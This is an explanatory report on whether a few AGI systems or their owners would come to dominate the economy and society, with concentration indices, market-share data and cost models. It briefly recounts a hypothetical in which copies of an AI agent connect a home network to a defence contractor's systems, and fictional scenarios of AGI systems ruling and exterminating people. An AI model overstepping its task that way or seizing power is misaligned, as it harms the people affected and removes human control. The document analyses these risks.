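# Whether a small number of AGI systems would become the dominant influence on the economy and society

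## What does the forecast claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies are trying to build it. Researchers, philosophers and some of those companies' leaders disagree about who would hold power if a company succeeds. A common forecast is that once AGI exists, a small number of AI systems, and whoever controls them, will influence the economy and society more than anyone else.

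Nearly every term in the forecast needs defining, starting with AGI, because writers use very different thresholds for it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes about "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and thinks at 10 to 100 times human speed. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, considers millions of "superintelligent" systems. These differences affect how much power an AI would give its owner. An AI that matches a competent accountant, at roughly an accountant's price, would not give its owner much power over anyone. A model that outthinks every laureate might, but it may also arrive later, or never.

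### What to count

Developers train a model once, at great expense, to produce a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters. They can then run as many copies, called instances, as their hardware allows. Three models could run as a hundred million instances, so one person picturing three giant machines and another picturing a hundred million tireless office workers may be imagining the same world. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and by his definition the whole country could be instances of one model.

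Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) examine this counting problem in *How to Count AIs* because courts will want to know which AI did the damage. In their example, set in 2030, the Claude app on someone's phone suggests fixing a slow home internet connection, and the owner taps "Yes". Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service built on a GPT model and a cluster of small open-source Qwen agents, while Alexa coordinates with all of them. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these AIs connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Whether the Claudes count as one actor or eighteen depends on why you are counting. If you want to hold a human responsible, you trace each action back to the person in charge. If you want to influence the AIs' own behaviour, you have to group the copies by their goals, since a penalty deters nobody if it falls on an AI with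 different goals.

Both groupings are useful for a forecast about power, but the raw number of instances is nearly useless. Amodei's definition allows the copies to work independently on unrelated tasks or to collaborate on one. If 30 million copies each serve a different customer, and the customers want conflicting things, the operator is supplying labor for other people's goals, like a very large staffing agency. The same software could give the operator more power if the operator can set all 30 million copies to work on a single project of its own.

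From here on, an "AI system" means one trained model with its tools, as run by one operator, however many copies there are. By this definition, if ten thousand organisations each run the same open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) on their own hardware, they have ten thousand systems. Those systems may well make the same mistakes because they share a model, but no single operator can redirect them all.

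### Few systems, few owners, few people in control

People who say a handful of AIs will run the world can mean that a few systems will do most of the cognitive work, that a few organisations will own those systems, or that a few people, or the systems themselves, will decide how things turn out. None of these guarantees the next, although they are easy to confuse.

A small number of dominant AGI systems could have many owners. For example, three systems might do most of the world's thinking, with each owned by a consortium of several thousand firms and public bodies. Banks already own SWIFT, the messaging network they use for international payments, in roughly this way.

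If three private companies owned the three systems, a parliament could still fix their prices, require them to serve every customer on equal terms and tax away most of the profit, while customers chose what the instances worked on. The companies would own nearly everything of value in the industry but decide rather little. American telephone companies operated under similar terms for much of the twentieth century.

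Within a company, too, the main owners may not be the people in control. Pension funds could hold most of the shares and collect most of the profit while a founder with special voting stock holds the control rights, meaning the legal power to decide how an asset and its proceeds are used. 80,000 Hours expects AI to reduce the layers of staff between a company's leaders and its work. If AI systems replace most of a firm's employees, the few who remain would direct a huge workforce that cannot resign or object in the way people can.

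Conversely, a few people could be in control even if there were many systems and many owners. For example, a government could command fifty systems from twenty developers, while the industry still looked competitive on paper.

In some versions of the forecast, the AGI systems themselves hold power, rather than the people who own them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional and very unlikely example, in which a large minority of humanity accepts two AGI systems as its new government. A world war follows between those who accept and those who refuse, the AGI side wins, and the two systems rule the survivors before eventually exterminating them. 80,000 Hours limits its profile to power held by small groups of humans, but says in a note that the
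 two cases can't be cleanly separated because many scenarios would involve some of both. If an executive approves whatever the company's AI recommends, for example, it is hard to say even in principle which of them is deciding.

### How few is few?

Economists have a standard way to put a number on concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Take every firm's share of the market in per cent, square each one, and add them up:

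HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent score 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight because a market with one very large firm and thirty small ones behaves more like a monopoly than a count of thirty-one firms would suggest. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be equally concentrated, which for these four firms is 10,000 / 3,000, or about 3.3. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the American competition authorities treat any market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

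The index depends on what counts as a single competitor, and with AI that choice can move the result from one end of the scale to the other. If the firms with 40 and 20 per cent have the same parent company and are counted as one, the shares become 60, 30 and 10, the index rises to 4,600, and the equivalent number of equal firms falls from 3.3 to 2.2. If all four firms sell products built on one developer's model, the same market scores 10,000 when measured by model. If each of a hundred million equally busy instances is treated as a separate competitor, the score is 0.0001, which indicates almost no concentration.

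The HHI also doesn't measure how important a market is. Four firms could sell all the world's lifts without dominating the economy or society. So a high HHI supports the claim that there will be few AGI systems, but the claim that they will be dominant needs separate evidence.

### What would count as dominant?

Share of world output is the most obvious test, and the one with a usable baseline. According to 80,000 Hours, no country today earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. The company figure is based on Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion is about 0.6 per cent of a world GDP of $110 trillion. This considerably overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes everything a shop pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value added at each step. The country figure may be slightly too low, because the United States is at or slightly above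 a quarter at market exchange rates, but neither correction changes the orders of magnitude.

Amodei's numbers look oddly modest against that baseline. He imagines AI companies, chip companies and perhaps the firms that build applications on top of them generating about $3 trillion in revenue a year, with valuations around $30 trillion. If a single company took in $3 trillion a year, its revenue would equal about 2.7 per cent of today's world GDP, or roughly a tenth of American GDP, and would be more than four times Walmart's. No company has ever come close to that. It is still far short of most of world output, and the share would be smaller if the economy grew fast, as Amodei expects. 80,000 Hours puts the world's spending on human labour at about $50 trillion a year, around half of GDP, and suggests that a similar fraction might one day go to AI labour. The gap between $3 trillion and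 $50 trillion partly reflects disagreement about how much work AI takes over and partly about how much of the value its suppliers can keep.

For individuals, the measure is wealth. By Amodei's figures, John D. Rockefeller's fortune, the usual example of extreme wealth in America, was about 2 per cent of US GDP, which would be $600 billion today. Amodei put Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion in January 2026, before most of AI's economic effect.

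A test of dominance could also measure the share of decisions that AI systems make, or that people make on their advice. No baseline exists for this share, and simply counting decisions would be misleading. Arbel and colleagues describe an agent that plans a poetry reading and settles the venue, guest list and scheduling conflicts without human review. If every decision of that size counted equally, AI would very quickly be in the majority, whether or not it had much power. It makes more sense to weight decisions by the money or number of people at stake, and to count advice only where it changes what somebody does. A minister who reads an AI briefing and then does what she would have done anyway has not given the AI any influence over her decision. The effect of advice is hard to observe, but an experimenter could give comparable officials briefings from different systems and see how far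 their choices diverge.

The third test is the power to block what others want. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". A supplier whose customers are all happy has not yet shown power in this sense, however large it is. Its power would be tested if a government tried to tax it, break it up or switch it off. A company can also have blocking power far out of proportion to its size. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, accounts for a tiny share of world output but could stall the whole AI industry by stopping work, though governments might not let it.

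80,000 Hours describes an invented scenario that involves all three tests. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex gets three of its nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI that would give the combined firm 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, predict collapse if he goes ahead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the two firms' systems draft most of the council's proposals. The tax receipts roughly correspond to the output test, and the drafting to the decision test. The merger dispute shows most clearly who is in charge, because Apex prevails over the president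 with only a third of the council's seats.

The forecast, as stated at the start, describes a weaker outcome than some of the literature does. Stead and Hobbs, for example, reserve the word "extreme" for cases in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people, in a way that entrenches itself and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The forecast would still come true if a few systems dominated for a decade, benefited most people and then lost their position to newcomers.

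### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the central mechanism of the argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities would also surpass us at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He said little about who would own the machine, but the phrase "the first ultraintelligent machine" in his title suggests that being first might matter a great deal.

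In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "singleton" for one possible end state, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. The definition is deliberately broad. A singleton could be a dictator with an AI, an AI with no human above it, or a democratic world government in which everyone votes. The definition concerns control and does not specify how many systems or companies there are.

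Two years later, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI might improve itself so fast, in weeks or even hours, that it would far surpass the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many developers who trade and copy each other's improvements, with early movers gaining an advantage that fell far short of total dominance. Much of the current debate about whether there will be few systems or many still follows their disagreement. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas together. It argued that a project with a large enough lead could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world completely, and might use it to form a singleton. The book also has a chapter on worlds in which no single project wins.

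More recent writers rely less on a single developer winning. 80,000 Hours still includes one developer pulling far ahead as a route to concentrated power, but adds another that would work with several roughly equal companies. Large undertakings have always needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run. Leaders have therefore had to keep their workers at least tolerably willing. If AI does the work instead, money moves from workers to owners, and leaders no longer need workers' consent. This route doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and it is mainly a claim that few people would be in control.

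### What people who run AI companies say

The companies have acknowledged the worry for years. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to avoid enabling uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". Amodei has gone furthest in describing the problem as under way. In the January 2026 essay, he fears a concentration of wealth so great that "a small group of people effectively controls government policy with their influence", while ordinary citizens lose their leverage because the economy no longer needs them. He adds, "I worry it is already starting to happen". His concern here is that a few people would gain control through ownership. He also writes that whoever leads in powerful AI may be able to increase the lead, since each generation of AI helps to build the next, a risk he calls a "runaway advantage".

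He is more afraid of governments than of firms like his own. Among those who might misuse AI to seize power, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and then AI companies, which he thinks mostly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. A reader may discount the ordering a little because he runs an AI company himself, though he also writes that the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny.

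In February, Amodei told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that there is "a certain randomness" to how a few people come to lead companies that will soon "power so much of the economy". Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that has come about "almost overnight, almost by accident". He also said that warning about risks is not in Anthropic's commercial interest. That may be true of warnings that the product is dangerous, but it is less obviously true here, since a company raising money would also like investors to believe that its industry will power much of the economy. Even if his discomfort is sincere, the prediction still deserves the caution usually applied to claims that benefit the speaker.

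In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a much bolder remark attributed to Amodei, that Anthropic might at some point be the only private company in the world. The investor Gavin Baker had repeated it secondhand, from people he trusts. Anthropic denies that Amodei ever said it, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026).

His comments in a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are more hesitant. He said there is "a limited number of players now" and doubted that three or four companies whose models all derive from the same thing would keep each other in check. But he also said that if AI models learn to build AI models, that ability could spread through the whole economy until nobody has a protected position, which he described as the economy "just flattening itself again". He placed this well after the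 country of geniuses arrives. On that view, the dominance of a few could be real but temporary, and he didn't guess how long it would last.

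## How concentrated is AI today?

Amodei's phrase "limited number of players" fairly describes the market in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI lead in sales to businesses, Google is usually third, and everyone else is far behind, though the order among the leaders keeps changing. The leaders depend on an even smaller group of companies for their most advanced hardware.

### Business customers

The two best-known surveys of market share come from venture-capital firms that own stakes in the companies they rank. One of them, Menlo Ventures, has invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic leads in Menlo's surveys. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that Anthropic had 32 per cent of business use of language models in working products, OpenAI 25, Google 20, Meta 9 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1. OpenAI's share had been 50 per cent at the end of 2023. Aigazine reports Menlo's later figures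 for 2025, from a survey of 500 US executives, as 40 per cent for Anthropic, 27 for OpenAI, 21 for Google and 8 for Meta.

Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, estimated around the end of 2025 that OpenAI received about 56 per cent of large companies' spending on models. The firm surveyed 100 chief information officers at some of the world's largest companies, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. They expected OpenAI's share to be 53 per cent in 2026, with 18 per cent each for Anthropic and Google.

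Menlo's mid-2025 figures measure use and a16z's measure spending, and the two firms surveyed different kinds of company. These differences may explain why the results disagree, though each fund's result also favored a company it had invested in. Either way, neither survey should settle who is ahead.

They agree much better on how concentrated the market is. For Menlo's later 2025 shares, the HHI is

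40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834

The remaining 4 per cent of the market can add at most 16 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared percentage shares, even if a single firm has all of it. So the market is about as concentrated as one with three and a half equal firms, and its score is far above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. In a16z's survey, OpenAI's 56 per cent share alone contributes 56² = 3,136 points.

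The concentration index has also changed less than the ranking of companies. OpenAI's 50 per cent share in 2023 contributed 2,500 points by itself. By mid-2025 the index for the whole market had fallen to between 2,131 and 2,300, depending on which companies held the 13 per cent that Menlo didn't assign. It then rose again as Anthropic built a lead. Some of that rise could come from differences between the surveys, but the market was highly concentrated at all three dates, even though the leading company changed.

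Ramp, an American company that handles corporate cards and invoices, publishes an index of which AI companies its business customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in April 2026, when 34.4 per cent of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI. By October, the figures were 44.8 per cent for Anthropic and 40.6 per cent for OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, had 6.3 per cent. The French developer Mistral had less than 1 per cent in September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. The Decoder cautions that the index counts paying firms regardless of how much they spend, and that it leans heavily towards American companies.

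These percentages can't go into an HHI because many firms pay more than one developer. In October, 56.8 per cent of Ramp's customers paid for AI. Since 44.8 and 40.6 add up to 85.4, at least 28.6 per cent of all customers must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is half of those that paid for AI. Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that the overlap was 16 per cent earlier in the year, up from 8 per cent a year before. He suggested that firms might want different models for different teams, or might be trying a second supplier before settling on one. If most were about to settle, the overlap should have started to shrink, but so far it has grown.

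A firm that already pays both companies can move work from one to the other fairly easily. That limits what either can charge, and prices have been falling. Developers bill by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell 21 per cent in one month that autumn. Ramp also reports that customers have more bargaining power than the two leaders, based on accounts from businesses that have signed or seen contracts with them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* goes further and argues that durable market power in AI has yet to appear.

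The companies' accounts give some support to that view. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Anthropic lost $567 million on $17 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). These losses suggest that neither company can set prices freely, but they are also what one would expect if both were spending heavily now in the hope of doing so later.

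Buyers have a much wider choice of finished applications than of models. In its December report, Menlo Ventures (2025) counted at least 10 AI products with more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue and 50 with more than $100 million. It is less clear how much independence this gives the industry, because an application company that rents its model from Anthropic or OpenAI can lose access to it. Among Ramp's customers, four lines of frontier models (Anthropic's Opus and Fable, OpenAI's Sol and Astra) accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending in October.

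### Consumers and traffic

OpenAI's ChatGPT has a very large consumer audience. OpenAI told investors in November that it had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, PYMNTS reported. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, around one in seven of the world's population. This isn't a market share, because the same person may also use rivals such as Google's Gemini.

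Token counts are useful for planning data centres, but they are close to useless as a measure of influence unless somebody also records what the tokens were for. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenRouter's traffic from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, was 7.3 trillion tokens on a seven-day average, compared with 1.4 trillion from humans. More than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which are text the model has already processed and is reusing. A developer could therefore have a huge share of traffic because its customers' agents reread the same long files all day.

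### How long a lead lasts

Market shares change more slowly than the lead in model capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index. It found that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

This is strong evidence that no company has yet secured a lasting lead. It is weaker evidence of open competition, because the lead can change hands 17 times even if only four companies are competing for it. The count also doesn't measure how large each lead was.

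The gap between the best open-weight models and the best models of any kind is a better guide to how many organisations could have near-frontier AI if they wanted it. Epoch estimates that this gap is about four months in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a gap of four to eight months in December 2025.

A company willing to use models a few months out of date therefore doesn't need Anthropic or OpenAI for most purposes, but surprisingly few have acted on this. Meta and DeepSeek, which both released open-weight models, together had about a tenth of business use in Menlo's mid-2025 survey. By July 2026, cheaper Chinese models had won some business customers without visibly affecting adoption of the two American leaders, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Payment records will miss some of this use,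 since a firm that downloads a free model pays only for the hardware. Still, the customers who spend the most seem to place a high value on having models four months sooner.

A company that falls behind may not stay behind, either. In April 2026, Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* described an industry dominated by two giants, with Meta and xAI apparently unable to keep up. Six months later xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, was gaining business customers faster than any other company on Ramp's index. Kharazian expects a three-way race, but SpaceXAI is still far behind, with a seventh as many paying firms as Anthropic.

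### Models that most people can't use

These comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test, and the strongest models may not be on general sale. Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model in the spring of 2026 because it was too good at hacking. According to Noahpinion, Anthropic planned to use Mythos to find and fix flaws in critical software before the public, including criminals, could use the model. Noahpinion expected OpenAI to do something similar with its next model, but noted that some people doubted Mythos was as capable as claimed.

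There are good safety reasons for a delay like this, but it widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, gives it to forty selected customers, and puts it on general sale in July. An open-weight rival matches it in November. The rival is four months behind the public release, but the forty customers have had a ten-month start, and the developer has had at least that.

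Even when a developer releases a model generally, it can sell a version that refuses certain requests and keep a less restricted one for itself and a few approved users. Developers are also heavy users of their own products. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If a company gets useful work from its best model for months before customers see it, public rankings will make the industry look more evenly matched than it is.

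### The leaders against the world economy

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to the share prospectus it filed with the American regulator. OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Both should be treated as unaudited, and OpenAI's deserves more caution because it comes from a private presentation to investors. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of $126,295 billion for the year at market exchange rates. Taking the quarter as a quarter of a year's revenue gives

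(16.96 + 10) × 4 = $107.84 billion

107.84 / 126,295 ≈ 0.00085, or about 0.085 per cent

The two leading AI companies have a combined revenue equal to less than 0.1 per cent of world GDP. Walmart's revenue is more than six times as large, and the $3 trillion a year that Amodei imagines for the wider industry is about 28 times as large. As with Walmart, comparing revenue with GDP overstates the companies' share of the economy.

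The calculation uses a completed quarter because the "run rates" that AI companies announce have been unreliable. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, about $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

But multiplying by four assumes no growth, and Anthropic's revenue has grown roughly tenfold a year, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Three more years of tenfold growth from its current rate would bring Anthropic's revenue to about half of world output, which is a good reason to expect a slowdown. Growth has arguably begun to slow already, though it is still very fast compared with any other industry. Revenue rose by about 144 per cent between the first and second quarters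 of 2026 and by 47 per cent between the second and third, a change Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

### The suppliers behind the models

The AI supply chain becomes much more concentrated further from AI developers. Developers rent or buy their computing power from cloud companies, which fill their data centres with specialised chips. A few factories make the most advanced of those chips, using machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

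| Layer | Main suppliers | Leading share | HHI (leading firms only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Three large ones (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) and many small | Amazon, just under 30% | about 1,400 |
| AI models, business use | Four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta) | Anthropic, 40% | 2,834 |
| AI chips | Nvidia, then AMD and firms that design their own | Nvidia, about 80% | 6,400 |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Three (TSMC, Samsung, Intel) | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 |
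| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | One (ASML) | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

The model row uses Menlo's later 2025 shares, and the other rows are rounded industry estimates. The cloud figures date from late 2025 and cover all cloud computing, so they probably understate concentration in the large clusters that frontier developers need. Nvidia's share is the least certain, because it depends on how one counts the chips that Google designs for its own data centres. But no reasonable adjustment would make the markets at the bottom of the table look competitive. ASML, a Dutch company, has no rival in the machines that print the finest circuits.

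Like TSMC, ASML has blocking power, because it could stop new chip factories from opening, and the Dutch government could order it to do so. As long as these suppliers sell to any buyer, relying on the same suppliers can even help keep AI developers on an equal footing. If the suppliers began to favour some customers over others, that reliance could decide which developer wins.

Favouritism is a concern because the companies have such close business ties. Anthropic has made spending commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, and its partners include Amazon and Google. It also names a contract with SpaceXAI, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, so it is a major customer of a direct competitor. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists reliance on a small number of cloud providers and suppliers as a weakness.

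Money also flows the other way. Seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani*. Those shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes non-voting stock of this kind as held mainly by "strategic business partners". Google competes with Anthropic, rents it computers and owns part of it. The HHI treats the two as independent rivals, so it understates concentration when one profits from the other's success.

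### From today's market to AGI

Today's market shares mostly reflect who sells the best tools to programmers. Engineering teams made up 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and 1 per cent of firms account for 80 per cent of what Ramp's customers pay the two market leaders. Many of those firms are technology start-ups backed by venture capital. AGI would have customers in many more kinds of workplace, and they might want different things. Kharazian suggests that customer service, a fast-growing use, is a good candidate for cheaper and faster models. The company that leads among programmers in 2026 may therefore not lead among hospitals or tax offices in 2035.

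Most of this AI still works alongside people. Freedom Bunker reports that Ramp's economists looked for signs of agents working while staff were away, and found that Sunday's share of business token use had fallen from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. That is about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments. AGI would be able to do most of that work without a person alongside it. Two companies with the same market share could therefore have very different amounts of power if one sells tools to workers and the other sells replacements for them.

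Over three years of data, the market had several leaders but was highly concentrated throughout. This gives little support to a forecast of which company will lead, but more to a forecast that there will be few serious developers, at least for the next few years. Hardware suppliers are the hardest to replace. The companies in this market together account for only 0.085 per cent of world output, so they don't dominate the economy.

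## Does the cost of building AI leave room for only a few suppliers?

The market for AI models was highly concentrated each time investors surveyed it, but it is young, and some markets start with a handful of firms and later attract many more. Costs will largely determine whether this one does. Training a frontier model is expensive, while running it for one more customer costs very little. Railways and water mains have a similar cost structure and a long history of monopoly.

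### When one firm is cheaper than two

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more firms could. The formal condition is subadditivity. If C(q) is the cost of supplying a quantity q, costs are subadditive when, for any way of splitting the total into q₁ and q₂,

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

Suppose a developer spends a fixed amount F on training a model and then c on each query it answers. One developer can answer every query in the market for F + c(q₁ + q₂). If two developers split the queries, one answering q₁ and the other q₂, they spend 2F + c(q₁ + q₂) in total, because each has to train a model. One developer therefore spends F less than two would. If a market is a natural monopoly whenever one supplier can serve it for less than two can, then any fixed cost is enough, however small, and most ordinary software, from tax programs to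 chess apps, would be a natural monopoly too.

Many firms still sell chess apps. Subadditivity compares the total cost of two ways to supply a market, which doesn't determine whether a second firm can make money. If customers pay enough above c, several developers can each recover their own training cost, F. The industry then spends more on training than it needs to, but having competitors may be worth the extra expense.

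The calculation also assumes that one developer can keep adding customers at the same cost. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, use a ping-pong ball factory to show what happens when a supplier can't. One factory may be the cheapest way to supply the world until it reaches capacity, but after that a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but each copy needs scarce chips to run.

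### How many developers can cover their costs

The number of developers that can stay in business depends on how hard they compete. If two developers sold identical models and undercut each other until the price fell to c, neither would recover its training cost and one would eventually have to leave the market. In 1838, the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described milder competition, in which each firm decides how much to supply, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price adjusts until customers buy everything the firms supply.

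Suppose customers spend a total of S a year on AI, whatever the price. If developers supply a quantity Q between them, the price is P = S/Q. A developer that already supplies q can sell one more unit for P, but the extra unit slightly lowers the price of everything else it sells, so its revenue rises by only P(1 − q/Q). It stops expanding when that equals c. With n equal developers, q/Q is 1/n, so

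(P − c)/P = 1/n

Each developer therefore keeps 1/n of its sales after running costs. Its sales are S/n, so it has S/n² left to pay its fixed cost. It survives if S/n² is at least F, which means the market has room for about

n = √(S/F)

developers. S and F have to cover the same period, so F is what a developer must spend each year to keep its models competitive, including research and failed experiments, and not the price of one training run. If customers spend $200 billion a year, the results are:

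| Developers | Price, as a multiple of running cost | Left for each developer's fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | $50 billion |
| 3 | 1.50 | $22.2 billion |
| 4 | 1.33 | $12.5 billion |
| 5 | 1.25 | $8 billion |

If F is $10 billion, four developers can make a profit, but a fifth would leave all of them unable to cover their costs. If F is $50 billion, two developers exactly break even and there is no room for a third. Because of the square root, customer spending has to quadruple before the market can support twice as many developers.

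The rule gives a plausible answer for 2026. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion in the first half of the year, or about $12 billion a year, on computing power for training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI together were selling at a rate of about $108 billion a year in the third quarter, so the rule gives √(108/12) = 3 suppliers. The match with today's market is partly luck, because the $12 billion leaves out researchers' salaries and the $108 billion leaves out sales by Google and all other suppliers.

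The rule predicts prices less accurately. Under it, each of three equal developers should keep a third of its revenue after running costs. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic kept about 85 per cent after the cost of serving customers, or 66 per cent after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. A year earlier the first figure was only 12 per cent, which fits the market that *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described, where prices barely covered running costs.

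Price competition is now much weaker than in Cournot's model, at least for Anthropic. The price of a token has fallen, but a developer's margin can still rise if its cost per token falls faster. Weaker competition leaves room for more developers than the square-root rule allows. But some of the margin probably comes from the shortage of computing power and would shrink if the shortage ended.

### Costs that grow with the market

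Under the entry rule, if S rises tenfold to $2 trillion and F stays at $10 billion, there is room for fourteen developers instead of four. But F may well rise too, for a reason the economist John Sutton set out in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

Technology determines some costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Firms choose others, such as advertising and research, to win customers from each other. Sutton called the chosen costs endogenous sunk costs, because competition determines their size and a firm that leaves the market can't recover them. Winning customers is worth more in a larger market, so firms spend more on it. If the fixed cost F rises in proportion to market size S, the number of surviving firms stays the same. A market of $2 trillion with an F of $100 billion has room for the same four developers as before.

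Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Large markets could be quite fragmented when firms advertised little, but even the largest stayed concentrated when firms advertised heavily.

The scale of the effect depends on how expensive quality is. Suppose buyers will pay twice as much for a model that is twice as good, and doubling quality multiplies a developer's fixed cost by 2^β. Each developer then raises its spending until a little more quality would cost more than it earns. In a simple version of Sutton's model, the number of developers that can break even satisfies

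(n − 1)²/n = β/2

The number of developers that survive does not depend on the size of the market. If doubling the quality only doubles the fixed cost, β is 1 and two developers survive. If it makes the fixed cost 23 times as large, β is about 4.5 and four survive. Even a thousandfold increase leaves room for fewer than seven. More firms survive when quality is very expensive because outspending rivals then gains a firm little, so no firm spends enough to drive the others out.

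Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models grew about 3.1-fold a year over fifteen years, and they say simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. At that rate, the $130 million they give for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 would grow to about $350 billion in 2030 and pass a trillion in 2031. They argue that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is "shrinking fast". But the market is also growing, and they don't claim to know whether it will grow faster than the cost of developing frontier models.

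Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its computing costs for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold. As a share of revenue, those costs fell from slightly over 100 per cent to 36 per cent. If other developers' costs fell relative to revenue in the same way, the market was becoming able to support more of them.

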